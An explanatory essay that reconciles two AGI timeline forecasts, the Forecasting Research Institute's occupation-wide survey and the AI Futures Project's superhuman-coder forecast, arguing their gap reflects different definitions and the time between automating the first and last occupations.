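Forecasts of advanced AI can be decades apart partly because they require different sets of abilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert surveyed gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records. Taken at face value, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%.

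The AI Futures Project forecasts something much narrower, a "superhuman coder" that outperforms the best engineers at the programming involved in AI research. Its *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published with the AI 2027 scenario, used a model based on time horizons and gave a median of 2027. An update a month later moved one forecaster's median to 2029, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2052. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts grew sceptical of short timelines during 2025, then in early 2026 suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

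Both forecasts could be right. Suppose there are 100 non-physical occupations, and AI overtakes the 90th-percentile professional in one after another, at a steady rate from 2028 to 2050, starting with programming. A correct forecast would then be 2028 for programming, 2039 for the average occupation, and 2050 under the institute's definition.

The main disagreement is about how much time will pass between the automation of the first occupation and the last. If automated programming quickly leads to automated AI research, and that research fixes the remaining weaknesses, the gap might be only a few years. If each weak ability needs its own data and practice, the gap could last for decades, and neither forecast requires a robot that can do housework.
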